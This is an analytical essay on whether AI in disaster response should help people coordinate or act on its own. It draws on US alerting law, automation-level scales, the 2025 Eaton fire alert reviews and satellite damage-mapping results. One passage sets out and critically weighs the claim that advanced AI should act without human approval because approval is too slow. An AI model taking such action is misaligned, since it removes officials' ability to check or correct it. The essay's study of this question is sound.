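# Does disaster response show that AI should coordinate rather than act on its own?

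## How disaster response works and what AI could do in it

Disaster response is the work that public agencies, volunteers and residents do to protect people during and in the days after a flood, fire, earthquake or similar emergency. AI systems already help with this work, and people disagree about how much they should do. Some would limit AI to helping people share information and assign crews. Others would let it act or authorize action without waiting for an official.

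Most emergencies begin locally, and in the United States the first responders usually work for a town or county. A large flood brings in several agencies that may never have worked together. The usual way to manage the resulting confusion is incident command, in which one incident commander, or a small group of commanders acting jointly, directs what responders do at the scene, whichever agency employs them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) includes this method in its national system for managing incidents. FEMA's training course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* traces that system to FIRESCOPE, a Californian firefighting programme of the 1970s, and describes its purpose as giving agencies a shared vocabulary and procedures.

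### From a rising river to people leaving their homes

Suppose heavy rain falls at two in the morning on the hills above a riverside trailer park. Six steps come between the rain and the residents leaving: detection, interpretation, routing, authorisation, mobilisation and action.

Instruments and witnesses detect the first signs of a disaster. For example, a river gauge records a fast rise, radar shows more rain on the way, and a driver calls 911 because water covers a low bridge. These signs don't yet establish that a park downstream will flood.

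Interpretation turns the readings into a judgement about who is in danger and how soon. A forecaster at the National Weather Service may issue a flash flood warning with a tag that grades the likely damage. According to the service's *Flash Flood IBW*, only warnings tagged "considerable" or "catastrophic" are sent to mobile phones. *Wireless Emergency Alerts for flash flooding reserved for most life-threatening events*, from the service's parent agency, NOAA, says the rule was meant to cut the number of phone alerts. All other flash flood warnings still go out by weather radio, the web and broadcast. The forecaster knows the river but may not know that half the people in the park have no car, which a local emergency manager can add. Together they supply situational awareness, which means knowing what has happened, where, who needs help and what is likely to happen next.

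Message routing is the task of getting a report or request to the person or team able to act on it. At night it falls mostly to dispatchers, who answer emergency calls and talk to crews by radio. FEMA notes that a dispatch centre can serve as the main point of coordination until a larger operation opens, so a few people may be taking calls from residents while also working out which officials to wake. Agencies' own systems often make this harder. In *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, a preprint that reviews 198 studies, Liu, Chu and Feng (2026) write that emergency services in many countries still work with fragmented data and incompatible platforms, despite great advances in sensors and communications. They say this problem prompted their review, but they don't estimate how much time is lost to it.

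The next step is authorisation. FEMA runs the national channel for public alerts, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, but does not decide when a county should use it. FEMA's *IPAWS TIP #44* leaves that decision to elected local officials or the people they designate, on the ground that emergencies are local. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* explains that the system takes one message from an authorised sender, checks that it is genuine, and distributes it to radio, television and phones at once. Distribution is quick, but getting approval to send the message can take longer. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* distinguishes the alerting authority, a jurisdiction with the power to warn its public, from the alert originator, the person who sends the alert and must follow that jurisdiction's plans and policies. More than 1,600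 alerting authorities use the system. Some plans may let the originator send an alert on her own judgement, while others may require her to call a superior first. The time between a request to act and permission to act is the approval delay, which was publicly disputed after the flood in Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025.

Ordering an evacuation is more serious than issuing a warning, and the law may reserve that power for a particular official. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3111* lets a mayor or a county judge, who heads the county government in Texas, order an evacuation when that official considers it necessary to preserve life or deal with the disaster. The Texas Attorney General explains that a county judge gains this power once she declares a local state of disaster. The judge therefore has to make two formal decisions, declaring the disaster and ordering the evacuation, though both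 may take only minutes if someone can reach her.

Mobilisation means getting crews, boats and buses on the road. Dispatchers can send the nearest units. If the flood needs more than that, the county may open an emergency operations centre away from the scene, where staff from many agencies work together in a building or online. The centre does not command the crews. FEMA's *Emergency Operations Centers (EOCs)* says it supports the incident commander, and lists emergency managers, chief elected officials, the heads of the police, fire and ambulance services and the director of public works among its staff. FEMA's *Emergency Operations Centers (EOC)* gives its main functions as collecting and sharing information, allocating and tracking resources, and working out what responders need now and will need next. Much of this is resource matching, which means assigning teams, vehicles, beds or supplies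 to the places that need them. Permission is also quicker to get once the centre is open, because the officials who can order an evacuation are at hand. Before it opens, someone has to reach them by telephone, perhaps at two in the morning.

The last step is action. Deputies knock on doors, a boat crew lifts out the people who cannot walk, and residents decide whether to believe the warning. Their reports go back to the dispatcher and the sequence starts again.

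Real responses are less orderly than this, and many skip the authorisation step. A dispatcher normally sends an engine to a house fire under standing orders, and a firefighter who sees water over a road can block it without calling anyone for approval. In such cases officials gave permission long before the emergency, by writing a procedure or by training people and trusting their judgement. Waiting for approval is a problem mainly when the action is unusual or affects many people, as with a mass warning or an evacuation.

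### What a machine can take over

Engineers had terms for dividing work between people and machines well before today's AI. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. For example, a river gauge that reports every minute almost completely automates acquiring information but does not automate selecting a decision.

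They used a ten-level scale for selecting decisions, based on Sheridan's earlier work. The scale applies to the trailer park as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer reads the gauge and decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists them: keep watching, close the bridge, warn the park, evacuate it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves two: warn or evacuate |
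| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends evacuation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It sends the message once the officer agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the message in two minutes unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | It sends the message and tells the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | The officer learns of the message if she enquires |
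| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | The officer may never hear of the message |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people | No officer has any part in it |

The largest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, a warning goes out only if the officer approves it, so nobody in the park gets one if she is asleep. Level 6 still involves her, but she has only a short period, called a veto window, to stop a warning that will otherwise go out. If she sleeps through it, everybody in the park is warned, even on a night when the gauge has jammed and the river is low.

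Parasuraman and his co-authors did not assume that more automation is better. They wanted designers to consider first how a given level of automation would affect the people who work with the system, for instance whether they would lose track of events or stop checking its output, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. They argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a dispatcher with a new flood model reads fewer gauges but has to watch another screen.

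The scale leaves out two things that matter in a disaster. The first is how much the machine controls. A system that lowers a single road barrier at level 7 has far less power than one that empties a town at the same level. The second is who has the authority to act. The model has one function for selecting a decision, but in a county the fire chief who wants an evacuation and the judge who is allowed to order it are often different people. A machine could take over the judge's role without taking over the chief's.

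### Three roles for AI in one flood

A coordination aid is an AI system that gathers, interprets, passes on or matches information while people decide and act. At the trailer park, the aid reads the gauge and the radar, estimates that water will reach the lowest homes at ten past three, and drafts a warning. It gives the duty officer the estimate, the draft and a list of the residents who need transport. She reads the draft and sends it if she decides it is right. The aid may automate nearly all of the gathering and analysis of information, but it stays at or below level 4 for decision selection. At level 5, the next level up, the machine would send the warning itself after a person approved it.

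An autonomous actor is a system that selects an action and carries it out without a person's approval. Using the same gauge, radar and estimate, this system chooses to evacuate the park, sends the message to every phone and sounds the siren. The duty officer either hears of it afterwards or has two minutes to stop it. A system with this veto window is still an autonomous actor, because failing to object is not the same as approving.

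Under automated authority, a rule or a machine grants permission that an official would otherwise have to give. Here the county has agreed that once the gauge passes 20 feet, the dispatcher on duty may warn the park without calling anyone first. The gauge reading is a trigger, a condition set in advance that starts an action when it is met, and the action here is granting permission. The dispatcher still decides whether to warn the park and writes the message. County officials also used their judgement, but they did so months earlier and about floods in general, without seeing this one.

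Automated authority doesn't require AI, and a version of it already exists. When a forecaster judges a flash flood serious enough to tag the warning "considerable", a phone alert goes out automatically under the NOAA rule. An arrangement can also combine automated authority with an autonomous actor, as it would if the county let its trigger set off the siren directly and software chose which streets to alert.

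Research on automation in disaster response often doesn't distinguish between coordinating and acting autonomously. Liu and colleagues first define emergency response automation as technology that supports or partly replaces human decisions, which would include a damage map on an office wall. Later in the same preprint, they define it as automatically starting and carrying out emergency measures with minimal human intervention, which describes an autonomous actor. Evidence that "automation" helped in a disaster may therefore support either role, depending on what the particular system did.

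### Where helping becomes deciding

The distinction between a coordination aid and an autonomous actor is much clearer in written procedures than during a disaster. Suppose that sixty calls for rescue are waiting and software ranks them by urgency. The dispatcher can send the boats in any order she likes. But if she is exhausted, has no time to read the calls and always starts at the top, the software is in practice choosing who gets a boat first, even though the county's procedures would still describe it as an aid. Software that filters out calls comes closer still to deciding, because the dispatcher cannot overrule it about a call she never sees.

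People are more likely to disagree with an AI's mistakes when they have more time to decide. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one meets. Participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. These were user experiments, not observations of dispatchers at work, so the percentages should not be applied to an emergency room. But the direction of the effect suggests that faster decisions may weaken the human check. Rastogi and colleagues' remedy was to give people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high, which helps only if the AI's confidence is a fair guide to when it is wrong.

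The same difficulty affects systems that write whole plans. Domfeh and Dancy cite DisasterResponseGPT, a language model whose developers gave it response guidelines. It produces plans of action within seconds for a person to validate, so it is a coordination aid by the definitions above. Even if that person must sign off on each plan, whether the system remains a coordination aid in practice depends on how long she has to review the plan, whether she can see information that the model lacked, and how often she makes changes.

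The argument about floods and fires reflects a wider claim in the dispute over how much authority advanced AI should hold, which is that such systems must be free to act because human approval is too slow. On this view, some dangers develop faster than people can confer, an AI system can recognise them and choose a response in time, and making it wait for approval would then do more harm than it prevents. Disasters are an attractive test case because delay can kill people and counties already give some permissions in advance. But slow officials are not enough to support the claim. The AI's choices must also be good enough that an official's refusal or correction would seldom have made a difference, and a rising river must be similar enough to the situations advanced AI would face for the comparison to hold.

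## The case that AI should help people coordinate rather than act on its own

The case for keeping AI as a coordination aid starts from where responders lose time. A large fire or flood brings together agencies with different computers, radios and chiefs, and their staff spend much of the night finding out what the others know. If most of the time goes there, a machine that chooses an action faster than a person can is speeding up a step that was already short. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

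1. Most avoidable delay in a disaster response lies between people and agencies, in sharing information, passing messages and assigning resources.
2. Making one actor react faster does not remove the delay between actors.
3. AI can shorten the delay between actors without holding any authority to act.
4. AI's main value in disaster response is therefore as a coordination aid.

All three premises are empirical. Timing actual responses could show that the first is false. The second holds only if the faster actor still has to wait for the others, though it looks like a matter of logic. The third depends on how well actual tools map damage, route messages and match resources. The conclusion also assumes that minutes saved are a good measure of value, but residents may care just as much about whether the warning was right.

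### How much time each role could save

Suppose a response takes a total time T, and one part of it makes up a share s of that total. If a tool makes that part k times as fast, the response takes

T(1 − s + s/k).

Here 1 − s is the share that the tool doesn't affect, and s/k is what remains of the share it speeds up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors when only part of the work can be split among them. However large k becomes, the saving can't exceed sT.

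In a hypothetical disaster response that takes 100 minutes, choosing an action takes 5 minutes, coordination takes 60, and travel and rescue take the other 35. An AI that acts on its own and chooses instantly would save 5 minutes. An AI that helps people coordinate would save more than that if it cut coordination time by more than 5 minutes, and it would save 30 if it cut that time in half.

The example favours the aid partly because it assumes that the autonomous actor takes over only the five minutes of choosing. Suppose that 25 of the 60 coordination minutes are spent briefing an official, waiting for her permission and passing her decision back down. A machine that acts without approval would skip those too, saving 30 minutes in all, as much as the aid. So the second premise depends on how much of the coordination exists only to produce a human decision, and how much, such as finding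 the buses, would be needed whoever made it.

Speeding up a step finishes the whole job sooner only if that step is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Suppose a bus needs 50 minutes to reach the trailer park, and the duty officer spends 20 of those minutes drafting the warning. If software halves the drafting time, residents with cars can leave ten minutes sooner. A resident without a car still has to wait for the bus, but a tool that finds a free bus ten minutes earlier would help her. A tool can therefore save an agency many hours of work without getting anyone out of danger sooner.

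### The warnings for west Altadena

The January 2025 fires around Los Angeles allow a rough test of the first premise. The Eaton and Palisades fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures, and within weeks the county's supervisors commissioned an outside review of alerts and evacuations. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that the reviewers attributed late warnings to a lack of resources and outdated alert policies. The reviewers' own summary, McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), describes a combination of unclear procedures, unclear decision-making authority, and shortages of staff and equipment. Its primary finding is that there was no single point of failure.

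Several of the findings fit the premise well. Los Angeles County (2025) reports in its digest of the review that responders and commanders could not consistently share live information, because phone coverage was unreliable, crews reported in different ways and agencies used platforms that did not connect. County policies also conflicted on who could decide on an evacuation. But the digest also lists a 38-year-old dispatch system, an understaffed emergency management office and too few patrol cars, and McChrystal Group counted more than 900 law enforcement vacancies.

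Calling all of these "coordination" problems makes the first premise look better supported than it is. A coordination aid might have put the crews' reports on one map, but it could not have hired deputies or restored power to a phone mast. It also could not have settled which official had the authority to order an evacuation, because that requires the county to rewrite its own rules.

Lake Avenue runs north to south through Altadena, a community at the foot of the San Gabriel Mountains. LAist reports that all but one of the Eaton fire's 19 deaths occurred west of that street. An extract from the full review, which Los Angeles County published, gives these times for the early morning of January 8.

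| Time | What happened | Minutes until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:55 a.m. | Fire burns the first building west of Lake Avenue that damage records confirm | 83 |
| 2:18 a.m. | A crew reports by radio that the fire front seems to be moving west along the foothills | 42 |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Incident commanders tell the emergency management office to send new orders and warnings | 25 |
| 3:25 a.m. | The office sends the alerts | |

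Relaying a decision that the commanders had already made took the last 25 minutes. According to a commentator in Government Technology, field commanders across the two fires made decisions, someone wrote them down, someone else phoned or texted them on, and staff typed them into the county's notification system. The commentator estimated that this added 30 minutes or more to every alert, slightly more than the county's own timing for this one. The delay fits the argument, because software that sent the commanders' chosen zones straight to the alert screen could have removed most of it without deciding anything. If the software had made the relay five times as fast, the time between the radio report and the alerts would have fallen from 67 minutes to 47.

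The 42 minutes before that are harder to classify. Commanders heard the radio report and began evaluating more areas for evacuation, but the published times don't show how long they spent checking the report, consulting colleagues or choosing zones. The crew said they were going to the command post to explain what they had seen, but staff there could not confirm that they arrived. An aid could have shortened the interval if most of it went on checking and consulting. But if commanders spent most of it choosing zones, choosing took longer than relaying, and five minutes in a hundred is far too low a figure for this fire. A system with the authority to send alerts could in principle have saved nearly all 67 minutes, but it would have been evacuating neighbourhoods based on one crew's impression of where the front was heading.

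For the 83 minutes before the radio report, commanders' main problem was that they could not see the fire. High winds had grounded every aircraft by 6:45 the previous evening. Callers had reported fire west of Lake Avenue to 911 as early as 10:50 p.m., but none of the addresses they gave appear in the later damage records. A tool that mapped those calls might have alerted commanders sooner, or it might have led them to send scarce crews to minor or nonexistent fires. The building that burned at 12:55 was also a poor indicator of where the main fire was, since satellite images place that fire east of Lake Avenue until after 5 a.m.

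Alerts did not get everyone out either. According to the county's extract, deputies also had too few vehicles to cover every neighbourhood, and older residents who were not following alerts were at greater risk of leaving late. Residents who needed a deputy at the door had to wait for a patrol car.

Altadena therefore gives the first premise partial support. Relaying decisions took a good deal of time, at least some of it avoidable. But the relay took up 25 of the 67 minutes after the radio report, well under half. Whether coordination took up most of the time depends on how much of the 42 minutes before the relay counts as coordination. One extreme fire also can't show what happens in disasters generally. Every responder the reviewers interviewed who had worked on other wildfires said they had never seen anything like it.

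### How after-action reviews can mislead

The most striking delay in the first account of the fire may not have happened. In September 2025 the reviewers reported that fire department staff in the field remembered suggesting, shortly before midnight, that all the foothills from Altadena to La Cañada be evacuated. Commanders did not remember hearing this. PBS SoCal's *After action report finds outdated unclear and contradictory alerts* described an hours-long delay between the suggestion and the alerts. On this account, the alerts went out more than three hours after one part of the fire department failed to get a message through to another, which would be very strong evidence for the first premise.

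At the fire department's request, the county then hired a second firm, Citygate Associates. Its *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) traces the exchange to phone calls and texts between 11:24 and 11:32 p.m. The texts named two zones in Sierra Madre, at the opposite end of the fire, both already under evacuation orders. McChrystal Group interviewed staff again and corrected its account in an amendment, *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026). The amended passage states that the texts do not confirm any discussion of Altadena. The texts don't rule it out either, since someone could have raised Altadena on the phone. McChrystal Group left its findings and recommendations unchanged.

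Citygate Associates concluded that commanders could not reasonably have ordered the evacuation sooner, though the department under review had asked for that investigation. Castleman, Ellis and Toohey of the Los Angeles Times had already written that the earlier report seemed to downplay how early the fire threatened west Altadena. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the county's response, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

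Hindsight adds to these difficulties because reviewers know where the fire went, so they can pick out the one message that mattered and ask why nobody acted on it. At the time, it was one report among many, and some of the others were wrong. McChrystal Group counted 209 evacuation warnings and orders across the two fires, and each required someone to decide which reports to believe. Once people know a late message was important, it looks like a failure of coordination, even if commanders had good reasons to wait for confirmation.

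The purpose of these reviews may also bias them towards the first premise. Los Angeles County says that an after-action report is not meant to investigate or assign blame. Consultants working on those terms can easily criticise policies, training and communications, but they will find it much harder to write that a particular commander chose badly. They may therefore count too many coordination failures and too few poor decisions. If so, many reports of poor communication would be weaker evidence than they seem, because they would all share the same bias.

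Citygate Associates' recommendations nonetheless give the coordination view some support. The firm wants commanders at very dangerous fires to appoint a specialist whose only job is to gather intelligence and advise them on whether their strategy is working. An AI system that did part of this job would be helping people coordinate. But Citygate also notes that in January 2025 the county had no policy of warning the zones next to those under evacuation orders. Such a policy might have led to warnings for some people west of Lake Avenue the evening before, without any AI.

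### What emergency managers and scientific advisers want from AI

Emergency managers tend to ask for help keeping track of events. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026. The 49 participants came from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations.

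At the first workshops, officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns said which functions took the most time or other resources. They named situational awareness most often, in jurisdictions of every size. One county official complained of still "hand jamming" information in 2026, and a rural manager described filtering out noise all day to find what partners needed to know. Later workshops, which included outside experts, produced a list of 40 uses for AI. Participants most often rated situational awareness uses as the most valuable, and gave priority to planning about half as often. The list also includes matching needs with resources and supporting cooperation between agencies.

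These findings show what the participants want, but they are weaker evidence about delay. A function can take up a lot of staff time without delaying a rescue, as with grant administration, which was also among the persistent challenges. The organisers also asked how AI could "augment" emergency management, so a participant who preferred a system that acts on its own had little opportunity to say so. The participants were not a random sample, and the Markle Foundation, which launched the project, wants to promote the adoption of AI in this field.

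The Markle Foundation's companion report, *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), presents AI as a "force multiplier" that leaves humans in the loop, and cites RAND's count of 1,179 AI-enabled products on the market. Greenberg and Anderson cite research finding that more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee. A tool that sorts incoming reports could handle some of the work a colleague would do for that employee, but she would also be the only person available to check it.

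Some participants wanted AI to do more than summarize. Several hoped it would identify triggers for action by comparing plans with current conditions. One official said her city was building dispatch software to send notifications automatically once a person approves them, which is level 5 on the scale of Parasuraman and his colleagues. The preference for coordination aids thus extends to the highest level of automation that still requires a person's approval.

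Scientific advisers in Europe support this view. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) is a review that eight experts wrote for the European Commission, using peer-reviewed research and reports from outside academic journals. SAPEA, which organises science advice from European academies, finished it in under six months instead of the 9 to 12 that a full review normally takes. The review concluded that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as monitoring hazards and assessing damage from satellite images, but is poorly suited to new situations, highly varied contexts and moral trade-offs.

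SAPEA also gives a reason why more autonomy could make coordination worse. Many people and machines work at once in a crisis, and when a system takes over more tasks, the people around it can lose track of what is happening. SAPEA warns that coordination may break down unless designers plan for how people and machines depend on one another. At the trailer park, a system that evacuates residents without telling the bus dispatcher could leave them waiting at the gate. If this happens often, the second premise is too weak, because faster action by one actor would add to the delay between actors.

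However, SAPEA did not compare AI that helps people coordinate with AI that acts on its own. It lists the principle that AI must support humans among its "deliberate positioning choices", so the review started from that principle rather than deriving it from evidence. The group also left robotics largely aside and excluded fixed rule-based systems that do not learn. Many machines that already act without approval are of those kinds, so the review provides little evidence about how well they perform.

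### Whether these preferences will last

Both groups gave their views under existing laws and with existing tools in mind, and a critic can reasonably say this explains most of what they want. An emergency manager who has no legal power to let software issue an evacuation order will naturally ask for software that helps her write one. SAPEA requires crisis tools to align with the EU's AI Act and other frameworks before it considers how useful they are. Experience with AI is also limited. Greenberg and Anderson found that emergency managers had not widely adopted sophisticated AI, and that their most common use of AI was language models for tasks such as research, note-taking and translation. People who have used AI mainly for such tasks may not be good judges of whether it could run an evacuation. SAPEA found so little research on language models in crises that it relied on general findings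 about their tendency to make things up. It also noted that AI's scores on technical benchmarks keep improving.

This is a strong objection to treating the preferences as evidence of what AI should do in future. The best reply is that the argument from delay doesn't rest on preferences. A more capable model could choose an action faster and better, but just as many agencies would have to act on the choice. In Altadena, deputies had to reach care homes, bus drivers needed someone to lead them through the fire area, and some residents refused to leave. Commanders had also argued with cities east of the fire's origin about how many people to displace and when. Better models would also improve coordination aids, so progress in AI does not by itself favour autonomy.

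The reply works best for evacuations and rescues, where many people have to move no matter who gives the order. It works less well for an action that one system can complete alone, such as sending an alert to every phone in a zone. Much of the coordination before such an action only brings information to an official and relays her decision, so a system that needed no approval could skip it.

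## What AI has achieved in mapping damage, routing messages and matching resources

The third premise in the case for coordination aids was that AI can shorten the delay between people and agencies without having authority to act. Tools that responders already use provide evidence on this, but the evidence is much better for mapping damage than for matching resources.

A tool can give responders faster information, bring faster help or save lives, and success at one does not establish the next. If software finishes a map of collapsed buildings at noon instead of midnight, commanders have the information twelve hours sooner. People under the rubble get help sooner only if rescue teams were waiting for the map and can reach the buildings. The map saves a life only if someone the teams dig out that afternoon would have died before the next morning. Almost all the published figures are about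 the information responders receive.

### How software turns a satellite image into a damage map

A damage map marks the buildings that a disaster has probably damaged or destroyed. Specialists at the European Union's Copernicus service and the United Nations' UNOSAT study satellite images by eye to make these maps, and the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team organises volunteers who trace features by hand. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *HASTE* that neither approach can easily cover every building in a large city on the first day.

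An AI model trained on earlier disasters might seem the obvious solution, but such models tend to lose accuracy on a new one. The buildings look different, the satellite photographs them from another angle, and there may be no recent image from before the disaster to compare. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, where Robinson and his colleagues work, therefore trains a new model for each disaster. Its web platform, HASTE (High-speed Assessment and Satellite Tracking for Emergencies), lets an analyst do this without writing code:

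1. HASTE joins up the satellite images from after the disaster and adds the outlines of buildings from existing maps.
2. The analyst draws shapes around examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background.
3. HASTE trains a small model to tell these apart in that particular image.
4. The model classifies every pixel in the image, and HASTE works out what share of each building's pixels look damaged.
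5. The analyst labels a further sample of buildings by eye, and HASTE uses her answers to estimate how often the model is wrong.

For a building b, the share of damaged pixels is

d(b) = (pixels in b that the model classes as damaged) / (usable pixels in b).

If an outline contains 200 usable pixels and the model classes 150 of them as damaged, d(b) is 0.75. The user sets the threshold at which a building counts as damaged. HASTE repeats the calculation with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the outline to detect rubble that has fallen outside it. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

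HASTE also offers a quicker method that needs no new image model. A general-purpose vision model converts the picture of each building into a list of numbers describing its appearance. Once the analyst has labelled at least three buildings, a simple statistical method called logistic regression scores the rest within seconds, and she can correct the results as she goes. Robinson and colleagues tested this on xBD, a standard collection of images from 19 past disasters. They measured how often the model ranked a random damaged building above a random intact one, which guessing would do half the time. The best versions did so 84% of the time with labels for 1% of the training buildings, a few dozen per disaster, and 92% with labels for half of them. A conventional network trained on all the labels scored 88%. The researchers call these tests preliminary and note that xBD's images line up with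 building outlines better than most images from a real response.

HASTE automates most of the analysis and none of the choice about where to send anyone, so it is a coordination aid.

### The earthquakes in Venezuela and Colombia

On 24 June 2026 two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck the Venezuelan coast west of Caracas 39 seconds apart, according to *Earthquake in Venezuela*, from the International Charter Space and Major Disasters. Two Microsoft engineers say in RTVE's *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados* (2026) that the first results of an AI analysis of the affected buildings were ready about 24 hours later. They add that the resulting map contains false alarms, misses some damage, and cannot replace inspection on the ground.

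The lab later mapped about 210 square kilometres of coast from five satellite images. Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft utiliza inteligencia artificial para evaluar daños en edificaciones tras los terremotos* reports that, of 72,162 buildings, the model flagged 8,410 as damaged and cloud hid another 3,004.

Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which summarises a Microsoft report of 22 September, reports that Catholic Relief Services and its local partner, Caritas Venezuela, used the analysis to find heavily damaged areas and decide where to help first. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, passed it on to other organisations. On this account, HASTE helped several agencies work from the same analysis, as a coordination aid should. But the account comes from the company that made the tool, and it doesn't show how much sooner any family received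 help. Ya Libnan also says that these uses do not establish how many lives were saved.

The accuracy of the Venezuelan maps is also unclear. Robinson and colleagues give error rates for several other disasters but not for this one. ENTER.CO's *Microsoft revela qué zonas sufrieron más daños tras los terremotos en Venezuela* says Microsoft compared the model's predictions with damage reports from residents, but doesn't give the result.

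The counts give some reason for caution. Microsoft's first map covered only the town of Catia La Mar, and Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) reports that the map flagged 9,134 of 29,027 buildings, or 31%. The later map covered Catia La Mar and the rest of the coast, yet flagged fewer buildings in total. If both maps used the same building outlines, the later one must have dropped at least 724 buildings that the first had marked. Cloud may have hidden some of them, and better labels or a stricter standard for damage could explain others. A rescue team using the first map would have had a rather different list of places to check from a team using the second.

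tportal's *Analiza razmjera katastrofe* reports that a NASA-backed analysis of radar images estimated that nearly 59,000 buildings were damaged or destroyed. That analysis may have covered a much larger area than Microsoft's, so the two totals do not necessarily conflict.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team tried to address disagreements of this kind by combining maps. Its dataset, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, draws on up to three AI sources, including Microsoft's map and a radar product, and assigns higher confidence to places where they agree. Volunteers then check the results. Agreement is more informative when the sources are likely to make different mistakes. For example, radar penetrates cloud, so cloud that spoils Microsoft's map should not affect the radar map. Two models that both use overhead photographs could easily miss the same building.

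The claim about Colombia is much bolder. The Charter's *Earthquake in Colombia* (2026) records that a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck the west of the country on 10 August, and Ya Libnan relays Microsoft's statement that HASTE's maps informed decisions within an hour of the earthquake. The first Venezuelan results took about a day, and HASTE's main method needs one to two hours after an image arrives. The quicker method could score a city in minutes, but a satellite would still have to pass over the area and someone would have to send the image. The claim could be true of some early map and some early decision. Checking it would require knowing when the satellite took the image, when analysts finished the map and when a responder used it.

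### How often the maps are right

Precision and recall matter most to someone using a damage map. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, so when it is low, teams are sent to intact houses. Recall is the share of damaged buildings that the map flags, so when it is low, the map misses collapsed houses with people inside. Robinson and colleagues report both measures for HASTE and the workflows that preceded it.

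| Disaster and place | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, Mississippi, 2023 | 86% | 80% |
| Wildfire, Lahaina, Hawaii, 2023 | 96% | 99% |
| Hurricane, Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | 82% | 96% |
| Hurricane, Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | 71% | 86% |
| Hurricane, St Elizabeth, Jamaica, 2025 | 91% | 76% |
| Cyclone, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | 79% | 97% |

The Rolling Fork result is the most informative because the researchers compared the map with data from the ground. Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023) report in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* that they produced the map in under two hours per satellite scene. Three of the ten researchers worked for the American Red Cross and the other seven for Microsoft.

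Elsewhere the lab usually checks its maps against an expert's reading of the images. This can show that the maps match the expert's reading, but it misses damage that neither the model nor the expert could see from above. For example, if a floor has collapsed under an intact roof and both mark the building as intact, the check counts the model as correct.

Robinson and colleagues also describe an outside test with much worse results. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) compared the lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye with the known condition of health facilities. The map correctly left 94% of the undamaged facilities unflagged but flagged only 43% of the damaged ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 clinics were damaged, the map would flag 43 of the damaged clinics and miss 57. It would also flag 54 of the 900 intact clinics, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

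Part of the reason is that HASTE assigns damage to building outlines, and the rubble of a collapsed clinic may lie outside its outline. When the researchers grouped the predictions by area, recall rose to 71%, but false alarms also increased. The map was therefore better at showing which part of a town was badly hit than whether a particular clinic was still standing.

The Turkish result is probably a better guide to Venezuela than the Jamaican ones. Satellites can see when a hurricane has torn off a roof, but an earthquake can crush a building's lower floors and leave the roof mostly intact. However, the Turkish map dates from 2023, and the lab has changed its tools since. Only a comparison with inspections in La Guaira could settle how well the newer tools did.

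These errors also affect how far HASTE remains a coordination aid in practice. A team that visits every flagged building will soon find the false alarms, but it will find the missed buildings only if someone also sends people to places that look intact on the map. If aid workers treat a blank area as safe, the model's output determines where nobody goes, even though HASTE issues no instructions. Robinson and colleagues say the maps help set priorities but do not replace checks in the field.

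### When the image is the slow part

Analysts can't map damage until they have a picture of it. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Microsoft's lab had staff ready, but cloud covered the area. Fortune (2025) reports that the cloud eventually moved and that another satellite needed a few more hours to take and send the pictures. In Jamaica, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the images of Black River, so the precision and recall for that town apply only to the visible buildings, fewer than half of the total.

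The wait for images limits the value of faster analysis, as with SKAI, a tool the World Food Programme developed with Google Research. According to Ya Libnan, the programme says SKAI delivers damage assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and at 77% lower cost. These are the programme's claims about its own tool, and they cover only the assessment, not the wait for images.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what faster analysis could mean for a responder. Suppose that a usable satellite image arrives 24 hours after an earthquake and that manual analysis takes another 26. If software does the analysis 13 times as fast, it takes 2 hours, and the map is ready after 26 hours instead of 50. Responders get the map a day sooner, which is a large gain, but the whole process is less than twice as fast. If cloud delays the image by two days, the same software cuts the total from 98 hours to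 74, and people trapped under buildings may have died before anyone could start the analysis.

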